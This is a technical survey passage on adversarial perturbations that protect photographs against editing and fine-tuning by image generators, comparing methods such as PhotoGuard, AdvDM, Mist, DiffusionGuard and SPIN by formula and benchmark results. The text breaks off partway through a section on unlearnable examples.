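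The best results in the 2026 tests come from varying the picture much more widely. A method called OPS averages gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies at every step. With noise of up to 16 levels computed on the ResNet-50, it fooled Inception v3 on 98.2% of pictures. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, its success rate was 88.8%, compared with 6.8% for BIM. Adding the decreasing multiplier raised these OPS rates only to 99.1% and 89.3%.

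## From misleading classifiers to disrupting image generators

An image generator has no correct label, so a protector cannot raise its cross-entropy loss. The replacement is a distance between something the generator computes and a reference:

L(x + δ) = ‖h(x + δ) − r‖₂².

Here h(x + δ) is either the generator's output image or an internal array such as the latent, and r is a reference of the same shape. The noise budget, the signed step and the projection work as they do against a classifier.

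Untargeted protection uses the normal result, h(x), as the reference and pushes away from it. Targeted protection uses a result that the protector has chosen, such as a grey picture, and pulls towards it. With g for the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, the updates differ only in sign:

untargeted: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g))

targeted: δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(g))

Suppose a generator doubles a pixel value and subtracts 50, so that 100 becomes 150, and the noise budget is eight levels. If the target is black (0), raising the input moves the output farther from the target, so the targeted attack lowers the input to 92 and the output falls to 134. For the untargeted attack, inputs of 92 and 108 are equally good, because both move the output 16 levels away from 150.

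The untargeted attack cannot start from exactly 100, however. The gradient is

g = 2Jᵀ(h(x + δ) − r),

where J holds the rate at which each output value changes with each pixel value. When δ = 0 and r = h(x), the bracket is zero, so every gradient entry is zero and a signed step moves nothing. A random start solves the problem. From 101 the gradient leads up to 108, and from 99 it leads down to 92. Segalis and Galili (2020), in *OGAN*, a paper on disrupting face-swapping programs, give the untargeted attack with such a start. Gu and colleagues can start from zero because they compare a one-step prediction of the edit with the finished clean edit, and these two already differ.

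An attack on a classifier works if the label changes, but a generator's output changes by degrees, so researchers also have to decide how much change, and what kind, counts as protection.

### Early attacks on generators

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, attacked autoencoders, which compress a picture into a latent and reconstruct the picture from it. They perturbed one picture so that its reconstruction would look like another, using either the distance between reconstructions or the distance between latents as the loss. On photographs of house numbers, with a zero as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros with the latent loss, compared with about five with the reconstruction loss. The latent attack was also almost four times as fast because it did not run the decoder.

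Their untargeted version usually failed. They penalized the size of the perturbation but set no hard budget, and because the distance between two latents can grow without limit, the search could always improve its objective by distorting the picture further. Projection prevents this by keeping the perturbation within a fixed budget.

The next targets were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. In *Disrupting Image Translation Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that using the discriminator's loss to attack a GAN was futile, although attacks on classifiers reuse the classifier's own training loss, and that random noise also did little. They proposed a distorting attack, which corrupts the output, and a nullifying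 attack, which makes the generator return its input unchanged.

### Disrupting face editors

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, worked on the same problem at about the same time. They write the untargeted attack as

maximise L(G(x + δ), G(x)), subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε,

where G is the generator and L is a distance between pictures. They tested FGSM, BIM and PGD with ε = 0.05, using 20 steps of 0.01 for the two iterated attacks. Some of their average pixel errors exceed 1, which is impossible on a 0-to-1 scale, so the pixel values presumably run from −1 to 1. The budget is then about 6.4 brightness levels and each step about 1.3.

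Ruiz and colleagues count a picture as disrupted if the error between the normal output and the output for the protected picture is at least 0.05. The paper labels this error an L2 norm, but the values fit a mean squared error. If so, the cutoff corresponds to a typical change of about 29 levels per output value. They chose it by looking at examples, in which errors at least this large came with very noticeable distortions.

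The table gives the share of disrupted pictures. StarGAN changes hair colour, apparent age or gender, and GANimation changes facial expressions. The other two networks translate whole scenes.

| Network and task | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, faces | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GANimation, faces | 0% | 34.9% | 30.4% |
| GANimation, ε = 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 83.7% |
| pix2pixHD, label maps to street scenes | 96% | 100% | 100% |
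| CycleGAN, horses and zebras | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, photographs to Monet paintings | 22% | 100% | 100% |

On StarGAN, BIM changed the output by an average of about 145 levels per value, more than 20 times the input budget. GANimation was much harder to disrupt. It uses a mask to replace only parts of the face and keeps the rest of the photograph, so a perturbation may affect less of the output. Its 34.9% disruption rate depends heavily on the 0.05 cutoff, because the average error under BIM was 0.046.

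Ruiz and colleagues compared several references on StarGAN. The figures are errors relative to the normal output, so higher means more distortion.

| Direction of the attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a black picture | 0.336 | 0.335 |
| Towards a white picture | 0.362 | 0.694 |
| Towards random noise | 0.409 | 0.532 |
| Away from the input picture | 0.319 | 1.444 |
| Away from the normal output | 0.335 | 1.574 |

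Pushing away from the normal output did best under BIM, but it had an advantage, since the loss it maximises is also the measure of success. FGSM's error of 0.335 in the last row shows that the program did not start from exactly the clean picture, where this loss has zero gradient. Pushing away from the input did nearly as well, and it avoids the zero gradient and does not require the normal output.

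They also adapted Kos and colleagues' latent loss to StarGAN's internal layers, using ten PGD steps. The best of 11 layers gave an error of 0.817, compared with 1.365 for a loss on the output. The house-number result was the opposite, so neither kind of loss is better for every generator.

### When the protector does not know the edit

StarGAN and GANimation take a second input, c, which selects the edit. Noise computed for a smile may not work if the misuser closes the eyes instead. Ruiz and colleagues therefore look for a single perturbation that works over all edits:

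minimise the sum over c of L(G(x + δ, c), r), subject to the budget.

This is the targeted form. The untargeted form sets r to the normal output for each edit and maximises the same sum. The paper solves the problem in two ways. The first method cycles through the edits, using the gradient for a smile at one step and for closed eyes at the next, and repeats the list when it reaches the end. The second adds up the losses for all edits before each step. The paper's tests use 80 edits for GANimation, so 80 steps need 80 gradients with cycling and 6,400 with summing.

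The experiment used 80 PGD steps of 0.01 with the same budget as before. Noise computed for the wrong edit disrupted 45.7% of outputs, and noise computed for the right edit disrupted 68.7%. Summing over the edits disrupted 53.8%, and cycling through them disrupted 75.6%. Surprisingly, cycling did better than knowing the edit, which should make the problem easier. Changing the edit at every step may stop the search from settling at a poor local maximum, much as varying the picture helps an attack transfer, but the experiment does not test this.

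A further experiment used the original photograph as the target, so that the editor would return it unchanged. Without protection, the mean squared error between input and output was 0.0215. Noise computed for the wrong edit reduced it to 0.0003, and summing over edits reduced it to 0.00002. The misuser gets no edit, which is arguably the best outcome for the person in the photograph. Yet these outputs would mostly fail the test for disruption, because a normal edit differs from the input by only 0.0215 on average, which is below the cutoff of 0.05.

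Ruiz and colleagues also tried adversarial training to make the generator resist protective noise. Training both StarGAN's generator and its discriminator on perturbed images reduced the share of outputs that FGSM disrupted from 100% to 17.2%, but BIM with ten steps still disrupted 87.6%. As with classifiers, adversarial training helped far more against a single step than against repeated steps.

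### PhotoGuard's two attacks

Salman and colleagues brought the method to latent diffusion models in 2023 with PhotoGuard, which has a cheap attack and an expensive one. Both are targeted. The encoder attack solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖₂², subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε,

where E is the model's encoder and z_target is, for example, the latent of a plain grey picture. A person still sees the photograph, but the denoising network receives a latent close to that of a grey rectangle. The attack needs gradients only from the encoder and never runs the denoising network.

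An encoder attack leaves the text prompt's influence in place, because the prompt enters the model after the encoder. For example, Salman and colleagues prompted a model to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. After the encoder attack, the edited image had visible flaws but still showed the men in wedding suits.

The diffusion attack puts the loss at the other end of the model:

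minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖₂², subject to the same budget.

Here f is the whole editing process, from encoding through denoising to decoding, and x_target is a finished picture, again plain grey or random noise. The gradient now includes the effect of the prompt, and the wedding suits disappeared from the example. Backpropagation stores intermediate values from every denoising step, so a full run did not fit in the memory of a 40 GB graphics processor. Salman and colleagues therefore backpropagate through only a few denoising steps, although the edits in their tests use 100. The perturbation still worked, but *DIA* (2025) attributes PhotoGuard's weak results on real-image editing to a mismatch between PhotoGuard's loss and the denoising path at editing time.

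Both attacks use a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps of 2/255, enough for a pixel value to cross its allowed range more than 12 times. At every step, the pseudocode in the appendix subtracts the whole accumulated perturbation from the already altered picture, which would soon take the total change over the budget. To match the formulas, a program has to subtract the perturbation from the original picture.

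A grey target is convenient, but the encoder attack also works without one. *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the encoder attack with an untargeted version on portraits, using a budget of 0.02 and 100 iterations for each. A face-recognition network measured how closely the person in the edited image resembled the person in the original. The average similarity was 0.833 without protection, 0.590 with PhotoGuard's grey target and 0.563 with the untargeted attack. The spread between pictures was about 0.25, so the two attacks were about equally effective on this measure.

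### The comparison with random noise

Salman and colleagues tested PhotoGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 60 edits of various pictures and prompts. For each edit, they searched for a random seed that gave a realistic result on the clean picture, then used the same seed on the protected picture. As a control, they added uniform random noise of the same strength.

The table shows how much the edits differ from edits of the clean pictures. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, as measured by a neural network, and is zero for identical sets. SSIM (structural similarity) is 1 for identical pictures. Precision is roughly the share of edits that could pass as edits of the clean pictures. The last column converts the reported peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) into a typical difference per pixel value.

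| Noise added to the picture | FID | SSIM | Precision | Difference in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.57 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 28 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 46 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 53 |

The control is the most useful part of this table. FID is usually calculated from thousands of pictures, and 60 are too few for the absolute values to mean much, but this limitation applies to all three rows. The rows rank in the same order on every measure, so the computed noise clearly changes edits more than random noise does.

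Random noise still moved the edits by a typical 28 levels, almost enough to count as disruption under Ruiz and colleagues' cutoff for face editors, but Salman and colleagues describe those edits as almost identical to the normal ones. The choice of seeds probably also adds to the measured effect, because a seed picked to suit the clean picture will tend to suit any altered picture less well. A real misuser could try other seeds.

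### What distance from the normal edit proves

A large distance proves that the perturbation changed the generator's output, but not that the edit failed, because the edit of the clean picture is only one of many good answers to the prompt. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind MI-FGSM) gives the example of a portrait edited with the instruction "make her a witch". The edit of the clean picture gave the woman heavy witch make-up, and the edit of the picture protected with PhotoGuard's diffusion attack gave her a pointed hat. The two edits differed by a typical 48 levels, but both followed the instruction.

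Distance can even rank failed protection above successful protection. Wang and colleagues asked an editor to put a hat on a person. One form of protection prevented the edit, and its output had a PSNR of 16.44 relative to the normal edit. Another let the editor add a hat, though in green instead of the normal edit's colour. Its PSNR was 11.60, and the usual reading treats a lower PSNR as better protection. Conversely, the nullifying attack on GANimation stops the edit completely but scores a small distance.

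Another measure is how well the edit matches the prompt. Salman and colleagues measured this with CLIP, a network that places pictures and texts in a common space, and found that the diffusion attack reduced the match. In a much larger test, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) found that protection increased the match (*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*). They protected photographs from a collection of more than 8,000 with PhotoGuard, then edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five random seeds. Some prompts changed a few details of the photograph's caption, and others described an unrelated scene.

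The edit of the protected photograph matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the clean photograph in 54% of cases for similar prompts and 62% for unrelated prompts, as measured by a CLIP-based score. With a second score, the figures were 62% and 68%. Random noise with a standard deviation of five levels also improved the average match. Tang and colleagues suggest that extra noise gives the model more freedom to follow the text, because denoising replaces noisy areas with new content.

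Their result is a good reason to doubt that PhotoGuard generally makes a model ignore the prompt. It is weaker evidence that protection helps someone misusing the image, because 54% is not far from the 50% expected if the noise had no effect. A good edit also has to keep the rest of the photograph, which a text-matching score does not check. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a CLIP-based score for "turn the person's hair pink" was highest for an edit that changed the person's identity and lowest for the best edit.

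Dong and colleagues instead test whether the misuser got a usable image. They count protection as successful if the edit does not follow the instruction or has serious flaws the instruction did not call for. Two versions of Gemini, Google's AI model, classify each edit, and both must classify it as failed. On 150 samples, the models' verdicts matched those of human judges 74% of the time, and the human judges agreed with each other 76% of the time.

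A retest of PhotoGuard on three editors used a budget of 0.03, or 7.7 levels, and 100 iterations. The table gives success rates for the instruction used to compute the noise and for five new instructions per picture.

| Editor | Encoder attack, original instruction | Encoder attack, new instructions | Diffusion attack, original instruction | Diffusion attack, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
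| Stable Diffusion 3 | 63% | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 75% | 51% | 69% | 55% |
| HQ-Edit | 84% | 62% | 88% | 51% |

Most of the fall in success rates must come from the new instructions themselves, not from the noise overfitting to the original one. The encoder attack does not use an instruction, yet its success rate still fell by 18 points on average, compared with 23 for the diffusion attack. The editors probably carried out the new instructions more reliably, with or without protection. The results do not include unprotected pictures, so we cannot tell how many of the failed edits PhotoGuard caused.

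Gu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, with a budget of eight levels, 20 steps and two other AI models as judges. On Stable Diffusion 3, the encoder attack succeeded for 58% of edits with the original instruction and 67% with new ones, while the diffusion attack succeeded for 66% and 64%. On InstructPix2Pix, both attacks succeeded for between 81% and 83% of edits with either kind of instruction. These results don't include unprotected pictures either, but they suggest that the diffusion attack's clear lead in the 2023 comparison does not carry over to newer tests. The diffusion attack is also much slower, taking 311 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3, against 8.4 for the encoder attack. This is why researchers have since looked for losses inside the denoising process that need less computation.

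## Disrupting the denoising process of diffusion models

A protector can change a picture's pixels to raise the denoising loss, which diffusion models are trained to lower. Computing this loss at one random timestep takes a single pass through the denoising network, while PhotoGuard's diffusion attack takes several.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced this attack as AdvDM to help painters stop others from imitating their work. It runs as follows:

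1. Start from the clean picture, with δ = 0.
2. Encode the current picture: z₀ = E(x + δ).
3. Draw a random timestep t and Gaussian noise n, and mix them in: zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n.
4. Compute the loss ‖n − n_θ(zₜ, t)‖² and backpropagate through the denoising network and the encoder to get the gradient g.
5. Add α · sign(g) to δ and clip it to the noise budget.
6. Return to step 2 with a new timestep and new noise, until the chosen number of steps is complete.

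Liang and colleagues used 40 steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255. They justify the loss as an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the picture, so raising it should make the picture improbable under the model. But raising an upper bound doesn't force the quantity below it to rise, so the case for AdvDM rests on experiments.

The main test used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for an object from a few pictures while the model's weights stay fixed. The misuser then puts that word in prompts to generate new pictures of the object. The test measured the FID of the generated pictures, where a higher FID means a worse imitation. For 100 photographs of aeroplanes, ten steps of AdvDM raised the FID from 54 to 123 and took 1.8 seconds per picture. Running 40 steps raised it to 186 and took 6.3 seconds, while 1,000 steps raised it to 212 and took 167 seconds.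 The last 960 steps therefore raised the FID by only 26 but added about 161 seconds per picture.

### Signed steps with a random gradient

AdvDM's gradient depends on the timestep and the noise, so two gradients for the same picture can point a pixel value in opposite directions. Work on classifiers had already dealt with random gradients. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted perturbations that would work from many camera angles and in different lighting. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises an average over random transformations T:

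average over T of log P(target label | T(x + δ)), minus a penalty for visible change.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" estimates the gradient of the average loss over random transformations by drawing new transformations at every step. This method produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. AdvDM likewise draws new timesteps and noise at every step, but takes the sign of the gradient after a single draw.

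Suppose a pixel value's gradient has a mean of 1 and each draw adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. One draw has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging 16 draws reduces the standard deviation to 2.5, which raises the probability to Φ(0.4), or 66%.

Even a 54% chance of moving a pixel value in the right direction helps over many steps, because the errors largely cancel while the small bias adds up. Each step moves the value by an average of 0.54α − 0.46α = 0.08α in the right direction. Ignoring the budget, 100 steps move it by 8α on average, with a standard deviation of about 10α. It ends on the right side of its original value about three quarters of the time. A picture has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so the loss can rise steadily even though many of these values move the wrong way.

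Averaging gradients before each step is not obviously better, because it allows fewer steps for the same number of gradients. Sixteen steps with one draw each move the value by an average of 1.3α, while one step based on 16 draws moves it by 0.3α. The averaged step would need to be about four times as long to move the value as far, and its scatter would then be about the same as that of the 16 single-draw steps.

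Signed steps can move a pixel in the wrong direction when the gradient noise is skewed, because taking the sign discards the gradient's size. If a gradient entry is −1 in nine draws out of ten and +20 in the tenth, its mean is +1.1, but signed steps will mostly move the pixel value down. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign, or accumulating them with momentum, reduces this problem. The problem could affect AdvDM if gradients are much larger at some timesteps than at others.

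Liang and colleagues found that AdvDM, which uses fresh draws, raised the FID from 55 for unprotected pictures to 186. A version that used a single draw reached 164. (It must have reused that draw over many steps, because ten steps with fresh draws reached only 123.) Pushing the encoder's latent away from its clean value, without running the denoising network, reached 175, so attacking the encoder alone achieved most of AdvDM's effect. Noise computed on a classifier had almost no effect, with an FID of 57.

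### Mist's encoder term

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the denoising loss with a targeted encoder attack like PhotoGuard's:

maximise the average over t and n of w · ‖n − n_θ(zₜ, t)‖² − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖₂,

where y is a target picture and w is a weight. Each step draws a timestep and noise, computes both terms and takes one signed step. Because the sign discards the overall scale of the gradient, w matters only as the balance between the two terms. The default settings are a weight of 10,000, a budget of 17/255 and 100 steps of 1/255.

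Liang and Wu wanted one perturbation to work against several kinds of misuse. In a test of textual inversion with Van Gogh's paintings, FID was 238 without protection, 419 with the encoder term alone, 466 with the denoising loss alone and 371 with the default combination of the two. The combination did best when the misuser retrained the model's weights. The evidence for combining the losses is weak, however, because each figure comes from only 50 generated pictures per learned word or retrained model, and the results for three weightings of the losses follow no clear pattern. Among four targets, plain black gave the weakest protection, and Liang and Wu recommend pictures with high contrast and sharp edges. Mist's target is a dense pattern of its logo.

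### The score-distillation shortcut

AdvDM's largest cost is backpropagation through the denoising network. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, leave this part out. For a single draw, the chain rule gives the full gradient as a product, written here without regard to matrix order:

2 · (n_θ − n) · ∂n_θ/∂zₜ · √aₜ · ∂z₀/∂x.

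The second factor describes how the predicted noise changes with the noisy latent. The shortcut replaces it with the identity, as if any change in the latent changed the prediction by the same amount. The program runs the denoising network forward once, without storing the intermediate values that backpropagation needs, and subtracts the true noise from the prediction. It then passes this error back through the encoder to the pixels. The factors 2 and √aₜ are positive, so they don't affect a signed step.

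An idealised case shows why the shortcut can work. If the latents followed a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best prediction would be √(1 − aₜ) · zₜ. The missing factor would be a positive constant, so the shortcut would produce the same signed step. Real latents are not Gaussian, so the steps differ, but Xue and colleagues found that the loss followed nearly the same curve with and without the shortcut.

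The protection was also nearly the same. With 100 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255, AdvDM raised the FID of lightly edited pictures from 62 to 252, and the shortcut raised it to 243. For the strongest edits, the FID was 297 with AdvDM and 299 with the shortcut.

The table compares the computing requirements that Xue and colleagues measured with those that Gu and colleagues measured in 2026 on a newer editor and graphics card.

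| Method | Memory, 2023 test | Time per picture, 2023 test | Time per picture, Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 8 GB | 30 s | 8.4 s |
| Score distillation | 8 GB | 30 s | 10.7 s |
| AdvDM | 16 GB | 65 s | 14.9 s |
| Mist | 16 GB | 65 s | 25.6 s |

The shortcut halved AdvDM's memory use and more than halved its time in the first test, but saved only 28% of the time in the second.

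Xue and colleagues also tried subtracting the signed step, which lowers the denoising loss. This made the edits blurry, even though a lower loss would be expected to help the model. They suggest that lowering the loss pulls the picture towards an average of the training data. In a survey of 53 people, with scores from 1 to 5 based on rankings, this version scored 4.34 for protection, PhotoGuard 3.23 and AdvDM 2.03. Its FID for light edits was 206, which ranked it below AdvDM at 252. If edits fail both when the loss rises and when it falls, a high denoising loss can't be the only reason.

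### Whether the encoder is the weak point

Xue and colleagues argue that these attacks mostly work by disrupting the encoder. In their tests, the largest change in the latent could be about ten times the largest change in the picture, measured on a common scale. When they decoded a protected picture's latent without any denoising, the result already had the blur or strange patterns that appeared in the edits. They also attacked the latent directly, with almost ten times the usual pixel budget, but the denoising network still predicted the noise reasonably well.

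A pixel-space diffusion model gives a cleaner test because it denoises pixels directly and has no encoder. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) ran the same signed attack on both kinds of model, using each model's denoising loss. The table gives the FID of the edited pictures.

| Model | Works on | Unprotected | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | latents | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
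| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The noise had almost no effect on the pixel-space models, even at the largest budget. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack failed on them too.

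Xue and Chen's explanation is that a denoising network learns to handle Gaussian noise at every strength, and the editor adds such noise on top of the perturbation. When an editor mixes the picture and the noise in equal parts, a change of 16 levels is only about an eighth of the noise's standard deviation at each pixel value. But the perturbation is still detectable. A 256 × 256 colour picture has 196,608 pixel values, and a program that knew the pattern and combined the evidence from all of them would find it about 55 standard deviations above the noise. So a denoising network could in principle respond to such a perturbation, and optimizing a different loss might produce one that it does respond to.

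*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss that maximises the distance between the features of the clean and protected pictures in the middle layers of the denoising network. On a pixel-space model for faces, edits of the protected and clean pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.62 with this loss, compared with 0.99 with AdvDM's loss, where 1 means identical CLIP features.

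Their result is hard to compare with the table above because they limited visible changes with a separate fidelity loss instead of an L-infinity budget, and used only 30 pictures per model. On DeepFloyd IF, the score-distillation attack disrupted the edits more than their method did, but it also damaged the protected pictures far more. Still, the face results show that a denoising network without an encoder is not immune. In the older latent models, the encoder is the easiest part to disrupt, and the denoising loss is a poor objective for attacking the rest.

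### Losses for inpainting and instruction editing

The editors in these tests start from a noisy version of the picture. Editors that also take the picture's clean latent as input are probably easier to influence, because no added noise masks the perturbation in that latent.

Inpainting models work this way. The misuser marks a region to keep, such as a face, and the model fills in the rest according to a prompt. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionGuard*, noticed that these models produce detailed faces at the very first denoising step, while ordinary diffusion models produce only rough shapes. Their loss therefore uses only that step:

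maximise ‖n_θ(z_T, T, M, x + δ)‖²,

where z_T is pure noise and M is the mask that marks the region to keep. The attack makes the network's first noise prediction as large as possible, and needs only one pass through the network per step. (The update printed in the paper subtracts the signed step, but a program has to add it to maximise this loss.)

The model discards the part of the picture outside the mask, so noise there has no effect, and the protector doesn't know which mask the misuser will draw. DiffusionGuard therefore uses expectation over transformation with masks as the transformations, moving the outline of its training mask inwards by random amounts at every signed step.

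Choi and colleagues tested 42 pictures with five masks and ten prompts each, using a budget of 16/255. They measured how closely the change in the picture followed the change described in the text, so lower scores mean better protection.

| Protection | Mask used to compute the noise | Four new masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.40 | 24.29 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.17 | 23.30 |
| DiffusionGuard | 18.95 | 21.84 |

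AdvDM, which spreads its noise over the whole picture, scored 24.27 on the new masks, almost the same as no protection. DiffusionGuard kept 45% of its effect when the mask changed, while PhotoGuard kept 31%. Varying the masks may explain part of this difference, but the two methods also use different losses.

AdvPaint, another 2025 method for inpainting models, attacks their attention layers, which control how much each part of the picture draws on other parts and on the prompt.

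*SPIN* aims at the finished edit without running every denoising step. Gu and colleagues run the editor for a short stretch, create four random continuations from that point and predict the finished latent of each in a single step. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts the velocity v = n − z₀ along the straight line zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + t · n, so the predicted latent is zₜ − t · v, which would equal z₀ exactly if the prediction were perfect. The loss is the average over the four continuations of

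1 − cos(predicted latent, latent of the clean edit),

where cos is the cosine similarity. *SPIN* takes 20 signed steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. Unlike AdvDM, it draws its random noise once and reuses it at every step, so its gradient is less erratic but the perturbation could overfit to those four draws.

The table gives the share of edits that Gu and colleagues' two AI judges counted as failed, both with the instruction used to compute the noise and with new instructions.

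| Method | Stable Diffusion 3, original | Stable Diffusion 3, new | InstructPix2Pix, original | InstructPix2Pix, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 84% | 68% | 85% | 82% |
| Mist | 56% | 66% | 86% | 83% |
| Score distillation | 64% | 69% | 86% | 84% |
| *SPIN* | 90% | 85% | 94% | 91% |

*SPIN* did best in every column, and its lead was clearest on new instructions for Stable Diffusion 3. The judges' verdicts don't always match how much the edits changed. With the original instruction on Stable Diffusion 3, Mist changed the edits almost as much as AdvDM by every distance measure, but its success rate was 28 points lower.

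Most of *SPIN*'s effect comes from the one-step prediction. On Stable Diffusion 3, the cosine distance between the final latents of the protected and clean edits was 0.06 for random noise, 0.28 with one continuation and 0.31 with four. Four continuations raised the time per picture from 10.5 to 16 seconds, and eight brought no consistent improvement.

### Making an editor copy its input

FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit are newer editors that use transformers. They split the instruction, the picture being generated and the reference picture that the user wants to edit into small units called tokens. For each token of the picture being generated, the attention layers divide a total weight of 1 among all these tokens. An earlier defence, DeContext, lowers the weight on the reference picture so that the editor fails to preserve the person in it.

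In *Copying as Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite, which is to increase the editor's attention to the reference picture. If the weight on the reference falls, the weight on the instruction and the new picture has to rise, and the editor can still generate what the instruction describes. They tested this by changing the attention weights inside FLUX.1 Kontext directly. The editor still produced plausible edits with no weight on the reference, but when all the weight in the first few layers was on the reference, it increasingly reproduced that picture, even when it was plain black.

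They then searched for a perturbation with the same effect. Let m be the share of attention that a token of the new picture gives to the reference. The loss is

the average over early layers, attention heads and tokens of (1 − m)²,

and the attack minimises it. Because the loss uses only early layers, the program can stop there and never has to run the rest of the network. The attack takes 1,000 signed steps.

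The tests used 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body pictures, with 15 edits per picture and a noise budget of 12/255. An AI model judged whether each edit succeeded, so lower success rates mean better protection. The third row uses a loss that raises the diffusion model's prediction error, much as AdvDM does.

| Protection | FLUX.1, portraits | FLUX.1, full body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full body |
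|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Higher prediction error | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Copying defence | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

The copying defence did best in three of the four tests. In a direct check of its main idea on FLUX.1, 80.7% of full-body edits succeeded when attention on the reference was lowered in the same early layers, and 5.1% succeeded when it was raised. Protecting a picture for FLUX.1 took 10.8 minutes with the copying defence and 16.6 minutes with the prediction-error attack.

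The name of the defence somewhat overstates its effect. In a faithful copy, the face would closely match the original, but average face similarity for full-body pictures on FLUX.1 fell from 0.78 without protection to 0.27 with it. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe many of the outputs as lossy copies, and some failed FIBO edits contain visible artefacts.

PhotoGuard's encoder attack changed the success rate by no more than four percentage points in any column, although it made the faces less similar to the originals. The encoder was the easiest part of Stable Diffusion to disrupt in 2023, but on these newer editors the most effective attacks act on the transformer's attention layers.

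## Protecting pictures against fine-tuning

To make new pictures of a particular person, a misuser usually fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of them. DreamBooth, the best-known method, needs three to five. The misuser pairs these with a prompt such as "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare word that serves as the person's name, and trains the denoising network on

‖n − n_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖² + λ‖n′ − n_θ(z′ₜ′, t′, c′)‖²,

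averaged over random timesteps and noise. The first term is the ordinary denoising loss for the person's photographs. The second is the same loss for pictures that the original model generated from the prompt "a photo of person", and it stops the model from giving everyone the same face. After about 1,000 steps, the misuser can put "sks person" into any scene by describing it.

LoRA is a variant of fine-tuning that learns fewer numbers. It keeps the original weight matrices and learns a correction to each, written as the product of two narrow matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix and a correction of rank 4, LoRA learns 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Textual inversion, the method used in the AdvDM tests, doesn't change any weights.

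### The two-level problem

With DreamBooth and LoRA, the model that the noise has to spoil does not exist yet and will train on the noisy pictures. Van Le and colleagues write the problem for k photographs as

choose δ₁, …, δₖ to maximise L(θ*, x₁) + … + L(θ*, xₖ),

where θ* minimises L_DB(θ, x₁ + δ₁) + … + L_DB(θ, xₖ + δₖ),

with every entry of every δ between −ε and ε. L is the denoising loss and L_DB is the DreamBooth loss. Adversarial training also nests one optimisation inside another, but there the attack is on the inside and can use the network's current weights. Here the misuser's training is on the inside.

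The outer loss uses the clean photographs, so the noise affects it only through the trained weights θ*. Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through the misuser's whole training run. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) note in *MetaCloak* that the record of about 1,000 training steps would not fit in the memory of most machines. Repeating the training before each signed step would also be slow. One DreamBooth run takes 15 minutes on an A100 graphics card, so 100 signed steps would take 25 hours.

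A toy model shows how protecting pictures against fine-tuning differs from attacking a fixed network. Suppose each of four pictures is a single pixel of brightness 100, and the generator is one number, w, which training sets to the average of the pictures. With a noise budget of eight levels, adding 8 to all four pictures gives w = 108, which is eight levels wrong. Adding 8 to two pictures and subtracting 8 from the other two leaves w at 100, so the protection fails. Against a fixed model with w = 100, the two sets of perturbations would look equally effective, because each perturbation raises that model's squared error from 0 to 64.

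### Unlearnable examples

The same problem had come up with classifiers. In 2021, Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced unlearnable examples, which are training pictures with noise that makes a classifier trained on them perform badly on clean pictures. They chose the noise to lower the training loss:

min over θ of the average, over training pictures, of [ min over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

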